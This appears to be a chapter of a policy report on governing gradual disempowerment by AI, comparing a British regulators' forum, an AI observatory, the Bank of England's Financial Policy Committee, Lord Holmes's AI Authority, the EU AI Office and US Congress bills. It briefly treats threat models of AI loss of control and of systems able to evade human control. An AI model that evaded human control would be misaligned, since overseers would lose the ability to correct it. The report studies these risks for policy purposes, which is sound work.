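The simplest reform would be to widen the British forum's membership. The Electoral Commission could explain how a change in chatbots might affect a campaign, and the EHRC could identify groups that lose work first. Equal contributions would be hard for small regulators to afford. If the forum's 20 staff cost £100,000 each, a fifth member would pay £400,000, which is 2.3% of the EHRC's frozen £17.1 million budget. Contributions based on size would be fairer.

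Choosing a member to cover employment is harder because Britain has no independent regulator responsible for the number of jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions could send analysts, though the other members might be less frank with a minister's staff in the room. The department could instead attend as an observer, as the FCA once did. This would let the forum compare employment figures with evidence about markets and media, but would not give anyone the power to stop a company from leaving posts unfilled.

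Parliament could also give regulators a duty to cooperate, which would make joint work harder to cut when money is short. Clearer rules on sharing information would help with joint investigations. Ofcom and the ICO can already investigate a company at the same time, as they did with X over Grok, but British law restricts what regulators may do with confidential information obtained from companies. A duty to cooperate would apply only to each regulator's existing functions, so it would not cover a harm that no regulator is responsible for.

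A public register of risks that no regulator is responsible for would address that problem more directly. For each harm, the forum would publish the evidence, explain which powers fall short and name the body that could act if Parliament changed the law. Regulators have already identified two possible entries: most lawful misinformation, and platform algorithms that distort voters' view of their neighbours' opinions. The forum could also record suspected links between domains, such as a link between lost newspaper traffic and weaker scrutiny of councils, and list the data needed to test them.

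The forum could start such a register without legislation, but its members might hesitate to publish entries that embarrass the ministers who influence their budgets and appointments. The government's own register of AI risks is a discouraging precedent, because ministers promised to publish it in 2024 and then stopped giving a date. Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring the forum to publish its register and ministers to reply to each entry within six months. Ministers could still reply that they intended to do nothing, and the forum could not overrule them.

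## Proposals for one body that watches the whole

A body responsible for jobs, markets and public debate together would have good reason to pay for the whole of the imaginary £2 million study, because it would count all £6 million of the harm the study could prevent. That is the basic case for a *central body*, a single institution whose job is to watch, coordinate or regulate AI across all domains. These jobs need very different powers, and people who want "an AI regulator" don't always make clear which job they have in mind.

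| Design | What it could learn | What it could decide | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Trends in each domain and links between domains | What to measure and when to raise an alarm | At most, a duty on others to supply data or to reply |
| Coordinator | Everything an observatory could, plus regulators' confidential evidence | Which regulator should act and, in some versions, how | Directions to regulators, but not to companies |
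| Single AI regulator | What companies know about their own AI systems | Which systems companies may sell or use, and on what terms | Fines, bans and orders to withdraw a system |

### Measuring how much influence people have

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track gradual disempowerment with separate metrics for the economy, culture and the state. They acknowledge that nobody has an outside standard for how well an economy or culture should serve people. An observatory could still record whether people's influence was shrinking.

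For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. When a payroll company buys software, statisticians record spending by one company and revenue at another, and the revenue then becomes wages, profits and payments to suppliers.

Even a perfect record of this spending could understate how much work AI does. Suppose a payroll company pays 100 clerks £30,000 each, or £3 million in total. It then keeps 30 clerks, who cost £900,000, and pays £200,000 for software that does the work of the other 70. AI now does 70% of the payroll work but accounts for only 18% of what the company spends on it (200,000 ÷ 1,100,000). If competition then halves the price of the software, AI's share of the spending falls to 10%, and its role would appear to shrink even though it does the same work as before.

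Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Official surveys in Britain and America ask companies whether they use AI, but the answers reveal little about who makes decisions. A manager who approves an AI system's recommendation after ten seconds would probably report that she made the decision herself. Spending by AI agents may be easier to count, since Visa and Mastercard have begun giving agents their own payment credentials.

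The main cultural metric is the share of widely consumed content made by people rather than AI. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through detection software, which classified about half of the newest ones as AI-written. But people wrote about 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. An observatory would therefore have to count readers as well as articles. It would also have to decide how to classify AI summaries of reporters' work, from which many people now get their news.

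Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues measured this in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) and found that federal statutes in the US and Germany had become longer and more interconnected between 1994 and 2018. But AI wasn't drafting statutes in those years, so a further increase would be poor evidence of its influence. A chatbot that explains a tax rule may even make a complicated law easier to follow.

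It is harder to measure whether voting still influences policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what middle-income and high-income Americans wanted, and concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten, so it was hard to tell whose wishes politicians were following. Political scientists disagree about how to interpret decades of recorded votes and surveys, so an observatory is unlikely to detect a small decline in voters' influence caused by AI.

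Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of harmful feedback between domains, and studies of AI's role in activities, such as lobbying, that turn one kind of power into another. The economy, culture and the state could each affect the other two, which gives six effects to estimate. Researchers could check whether newspapers closed sooner or fewer people voted in towns that lost payroll jobs than in similar towns that didn't. They would need job losses whose cause was unrelated to each town's earlier decline, such as a company choosing at random which offices to close, but companies rarely do that. American lobbying registers record clients and spending, but not whether AI wrote lobbyists' letters.

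An observatory could immediately track labour's share of income, hiring in occupations exposed to AI, chatbot use and visits to news sites. It could also roughly estimate AI's share of what people read. It could not yet measure AI's share of corporate decisions or the strength of the links between domains, and those links are the main reason for wanting a central observatory. These gaps are a reason to fund the research, and also to keep expectations modest for the first few annual reports.

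### What an observatory could change

An observatory could publish its findings without anyone acting on them, a weakness Schwab and colleagues found in almost all the bodies that evaluate AI systems in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. But a body without enforcement powers can still have some effect. Britain's Climate Change Committee, for example, advises on legal limits for the country's emissions and reports on progress every year, and ministers must reply to Parliament. When campaigners challenged the government's plans for meeting those limits, the High Court ruled against ministers in 2022 and again in 2024.

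The committee's advice carries weight because Parliament set a target in tonnes of greenhouse gases. No law sets a target for human influence, and nobody could write a sensible one today. Parliament could instead attach a duty to a simpler measure, such as entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI. If hiring fell by more than a stated percentage over two years, ministers would have to explain within six months what they intended to do, and publicly defend any decision to do nothing.

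Measuring culture could expose people's political views to the government. Kulveit and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of AI systems in use and of their influence on users. Finding out whether chatbots are changing people's political opinions requires looking at what chatbots tell people and how people respond. A government that held those conversations would know a great deal about its critics, which would be a small case of the shifted burden. An observatory could reduce this risk by relying on paid volunteers, publishing only totals and keeping the records away from ministers. Its figures would be less complete, but the protection seems worth it.

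### Sound banks that fail together

Before the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. After the crisis, governments expanded *macroprudential oversight*, the supervision of the financial system as a whole, because a precaution that protects one bank can endanger all of them.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and £5 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, so its capital is 5% of its assets. It then loses £1 billion, which leaves £4 billion of capital and £99 billion of assets. To get back to 5%, it must shrink to £80 billion of assets, so it sells £19 billion of bonds and uses the money to repay debt. A supervisor would approve, but if ten banks in the same position sell £190 billion of similar bonds at once, the price falls, every bank makes a new loss, and all of them have to sell again.

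The payroll companies are in a roughly similar position. Each one can sensibly cut its staff, and an official who examined them one at a time would find ten healthy businesses. People who want a coordinator for AI often look to finance because of this resemblance.

Britain's macroprudential body is the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) at the Bank of England. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes its job as identifying risks to financial stability and agreeing policy actions to protect the system's resilience. Parliament put the committee on a legal footing in the Financial Services Act 2012 and gave it several kinds of power:

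- It sets a *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can draw on in bad ones.
- It can direct the bank and conduct regulators on a list of matters that Parliament has approved, including some limits on mortgages.
- It can make recommendations to those regulators on other matters, which they must follow or publicly explain why not.
- It can advise the Treasury that an unregulated activity should be regulated.

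### The Financial Policy Committee's record

The committee's rule on mortgages is a good example of dealing with cumulative harm. In 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times a borrower's income make up no more than 15% of new mortgages. One family borrowing five times its income poses no threat to the country, so the rule limits how many such loans are made without forbidding them. In 2025 the committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the total across all lenders stayed near the limit, which comes even closer to regulating the total directly.

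The buffer has also proved useful. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, the committee cut it from 1% to zero, a cut it estimated would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The banking system withstood the shock, but governments also spent heavily on wages and loan guarantees, so it is hard to know how much the committee's decision helped.

Its worst episode came in September 2022, when government bond prices fell sharply after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts. British pension funds that had borrowed to invest in these bonds had to sell some to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. The committee had studied this risk in 2018, but nobody had made sure that the funds could survive so large a shock. Many of the investment vehicles were based in Ireland, and the pension schemes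 had their own regulator. So a central body with strong powers, good data and a clear mandate identified the danger four years early but didn't prevent it.

### The warning on AI borrowing

In November 2026 the committee turned to how companies pay for AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products.

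*BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the biggest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chip makers and data centre operators, they are borrowing more than the British government. The cloud companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments are leases and guarantees to separate companies and do not appear on the cloud companies' own balance sheets, so outsiders find it hard to judge whether the cloud companies can meet them.

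The Bank also warned that if investors stopped believing in AI's future revenues, shares would fall, and funds that had bought shares with borrowed money might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses. This would raise governments' borrowing costs. A supervisor who looked only at one bank or one bond fund could easily miss this sequence. The warning is decent evidence that a central body can find cross-domain effects, at least when all the domains are financial.

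The committee can't tell an American company to borrow less, but it can make banks in Britain better able to withstand losses. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the committee has kept the capital buffer at 2%. At that rate, a bank whose British loans total £100 billion after adjusting for risk needs an extra £2 billion of capital.

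The warning, though, misses the structural harm AI could do by succeeding. The committee worries mainly that AI will earn less than investors expect, or that it will cause cyber-attacks and breakdowns. If AI succeeds, the cloud companies will repay their bonds, but the payroll clerks will lose their jobs. The committee would have reason to consider the clerks only if enough of them fell behind on their mortgages to threaten the banks.

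### Where AI differs from finance

The committee can add up the risks in a bank, a pension fund and a hedge fund because it can express them all in pounds. A coordinator for AI would have to compare a thousand lost jobs with a closed newspaper and a fall in turnout at local elections. It could put a number on each, but the total would depend on its political judgement of how much each one mattered. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in November that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which safety risks from advanced models to accept, and the argument applies at least as well to jobs and newspapers.

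Finance also has clearer boundaries. Officials have a list of the banks, whereas almost any employer can buy AI software. The difference is smaller than it looks, because financial risk easily moves to places that supervisors watch less closely, as the Irish pension vehicles and the data centre leases show. But if a well-equipped committee struggles to follow risk there, a coordinator for the whole economy would struggle much more.

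Regulators also have centuries of bank failures to learn from, and can test whether today's banks would survive the events of 2008. No society has gone through gradual disempowerment, so a coordinator would have no earlier cases to show which warning signs matter. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that financial markets, though complex, operate within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation, while AI systems react to their own effects and are harder to see into.

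The committee's aim is also uncontroversial, even when its methods aren't, because almost nobody gains when banks collapse. But customers and shareholders gain when automation lowers payroll costs, so a coordinator that slowed it would be taking sides. The coordinator would also have no obvious equivalent of a capital buffer. The closest might be a tax on employment that fell automatically when hiring fell, but the Treasury and Parliament would have to create it.

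The committee's power to make public recommendations is probably what transfers best from finance. A coordinator could recommend that the CMA open a market investigation, and the CMA would have to do so or explain its refusal. The coordinator could also advise ministers that no regulator had the power to deal with a particular harm. Neither would require a common unit or any power over employers.

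### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

The best-known British proposal for a coordinator is the AI Authority in Lord Holmes's private member's bill, which he first introduced in 2023. Holmes (2026) describes a statutory body that would coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor systemic AI risks. Under the version he introduced in March 2025, the Authority would also have reviewed existing laws, assessed risks across the economy and accredited independent auditors of AI. It was to "ensure" that regulators took account of AI and followed consistent approaches, but the bill did not specify what it could do if a regulator refused.

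The Authority's duties to find gaps and assess risks across the economy could cover structural harm. If it took them seriously, it could report that nobody was responsible for the payroll clerks, and could study the clerks and the newspapers together. But Holmes argues for it mainly on the grounds of regulators' weak expertise, creators' copyright and individual rights, so structural harm might not be a high priority. He cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent regulator, which is strong evidence of that support but much weaker evidence about which powers people would give it.

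Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a stronger coordinator, a National AI Centre with statutory powers. The centre could lead the existing cooperation forum, make sure regulators give AI principles priority in their business plans, and fill gaps as well as identify them. Filling a gap would require new legal powers or a change to some regulator's remit, so this design starts to resemble a single regulator.

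Both proposals would put the body in statute. Recent history suggests that this matters, because a body that exists only by ministers' choice can disappear in a reorganisation without a vote in Parliament. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life rejected a new AI regulator but thought existing regulators were unlikely to cope without guidance from a central body. Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reports that the committee wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to fill this role and supported plans to give it a statutory basis. The centre never got that basis. Ministers renamed it and made it a unit of DSIT in 2024, and two years later DSIT itself no longer existed.

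Critics may say that a remit to monitor risks across the economy has no limits. Holmes himself, in *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)*, told the Lords that it was "as good as pointless—worse, harmful" simply to add more statutory objectives. Parliament could address this problem as it did with the FPC, by letting the Authority study and comment on anything but give orders only on a short list of matters that Parliament had approved.

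Parliament could also do some of this work itself. In Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report) Debate* (2024), a peer recalled cross-party support for a joint committee of both Houses to oversee digital regulation. Such a committee could question the CMA, Ofcom and the employment minister together, which the human rights inquiry did not do in its February session with regulators. It would cost little and give ministers no new powers. But MPs and peers have limited time and few staff, so a joint committee would work better with an observatory to supply the figures.

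### A single AI regulator

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an independent statutory body to oversee AI, after finding that nobody coordinated the existing regulators. The body would receive people's concerns about AI, monitor harms and risks, issue codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems, and punish wrongdoing. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, wanted a regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

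Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, adds that the regulator could take systems off the market. The committee would require prior approval for high-risk systems and ban some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban developing and supplying very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control.

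These powers would do little for the payroll clerks. The committee wants lighter rules for low-risk AI, and its examples include simple administrative tasks, so payroll software might well qualify. Even if the regulator withdrew one payroll program, employers could buy another. To protect the clerks, the regulator would have to forbid payroll automation altogether, and most people would expect Parliament to make a decision that affects the whole economy. Human rights law offers little help either. Britain has ratified a United Nations treaty that recognises a right to work, but people cannot enforce that right directly in British courts.

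The ban on very powerful systems could have much more effect on gradual disempowerment, which depends on AI that can replace people almost everywhere. If "very serious harm" included the loss of most people's work, the ban might keep such AI out of Britain. But the committee was chiefly thinking of systems that escape control, and a system that obeys its owners can still replace their staff. Companies elsewhere would also keep building such systems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if only some countries give up AI's economic benefits, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

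The government had two months to reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had hoped that Narayan's promotion to a post attending Cabinet would help its case. The deadline passed on 14 November, and three days later a group of campaigners and academics wrote to the prime minister to complain that no response had appeared. Open Rights Group, one of the signatories, published the text on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed "with no commitments", and there was still no sign of a reply in early December. British governments often answer committees late, so the delay doesn't amount to a refusal. Ministers' repeated defence of sectoral oversight is better evidence of their likely reply.

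### Specialists and lobbyists

A single regulator could weaken the existing ones by hiring their experts, who are already scarce outside Ofcom. If a new body employed 100 people at £100,000 each, it would cost £10 million a year, or 58% of the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget. Regulators that have been refused more funding might reasonably ask why the government would fund a new body instead.

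The damage would depend on how Parliament divided the work. The Financial Policy Committee did not replace the people who supervise individual banks, and it relies on their knowledge. An AI regulator could likewise deal with developers and leave hospitals, banks and broadcasters to the regulators that know them. It would then help with faulty models, but responsibility for structural harms in those sectors would remain as divided as it is now.

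Companies would have a strong incentive to influence a regulator that could take their products off the market. The peer who recalled support for a joint committee also complained of "ferocious lobbying of government and regulator" by the world's most powerful companies, at a time when several regulators shared the work. Companies would have less reason to lobby an observatory, because it could not ban anything. But it might depend on AI companies for its data, as the US Department of Labor now does, and a company can influence a study by choosing which figures to share.

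### The EU's AI Office

The EU already has something close to a single regulator for one part of AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test models. From August 2026, the AI Act also provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that repeated delays and fragile political support have weakened the Act.

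The office's strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act defines in a way that probably excludes some structural harms. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU's market, and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model. Large job losses in payroll offices could meet the tests of impact and spread. But a cheap, older model can do payroll too, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and would probably fall outside the definition.

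Hacker and colleagues think this restriction is a mistake. In finance, they note, systemic risk comes from how institutions interact, not from how sophisticated any one of them is. Under the restriction, an older model may also stop counting as among the most advanced when better ones appear, even if just as many companies use it for the same purposes and the danger hasn't changed. Hacker and colleagues would also drop the test of market impact, because harm to democracy or to people's rights can be serious without affecting trade.

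The code of practice that guides developers narrows the focus further by listing four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code must also consider risks to society as a whole, so a conscientious company could assess its effect on jobs. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies or the AI Office will in practice look much beyond the four listed risks.

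They propose judging systemic risk by its scale, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether the harm is reversible, and how far it can spread through connected systems. Gradual disempowerment, if it happened, would qualify as systemic on all four criteria. Most of their examples are systems that go wrong, such as biased hiring tools and chatbots that state falsehoods. But they also include AI's energy use, which does harm even when everything works as intended, so the framework can cover structural harm though they didn't design it for that.

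The EU's experience also suggests that putting everything in one institution doesn't remove internal boundaries. The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but with different teams. If a large platform builds a model into its service, the AI Act presumes that the platform's assessment under the Digital Services Act is enough unless significant new risks appear. A Commission proposal would give the Digital Services Act team sole charge of some investigations into such combined systems. Hacker and colleagues want the two assessments to inform each other, because a recommendation algorithm can spread a model's occasional error to millions of people. A new British regulator with separate departments for jobs, markets and media could face the same problem.

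### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Likely effect on structural harm |
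|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Little, since it concerns dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Little, unless officials could refuse approval because of effects on jobs or markets |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Possibly large, but only as a side effect of slowing AI |

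On this account, none of the three is designed to address harm from models that work properly. A regulator that tested a model for dangerous abilities would have no reason to track how many payroll clerks it replaced. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, but employers intend the software to replace clerks.

The draft's power to limit the growth of capabilities is different because it would affect every domain at once. If AI improved more slowly, clerks would have more time to retrain, newspapers to find new income and regulators to understand what was happening. Of the other British and European proposals, only the human rights committee's ban on very powerful systems is similar. The power to limit growth would not affect the models employers can already buy, which may be good enough to replace a lot of office work.

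The shifted burden would also be heaviest with a power like this. The government could decide how quickly the country's most valuable companies develop their main product, so those companies would have strong reasons to stay on good terms with it. The regulator would be part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Congress could require published reasons, court review and an expiry date for each limit. Congress would still be relying on the government to behave well in order to protect people from losing influence to AI, when, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will have less and less need to do so.
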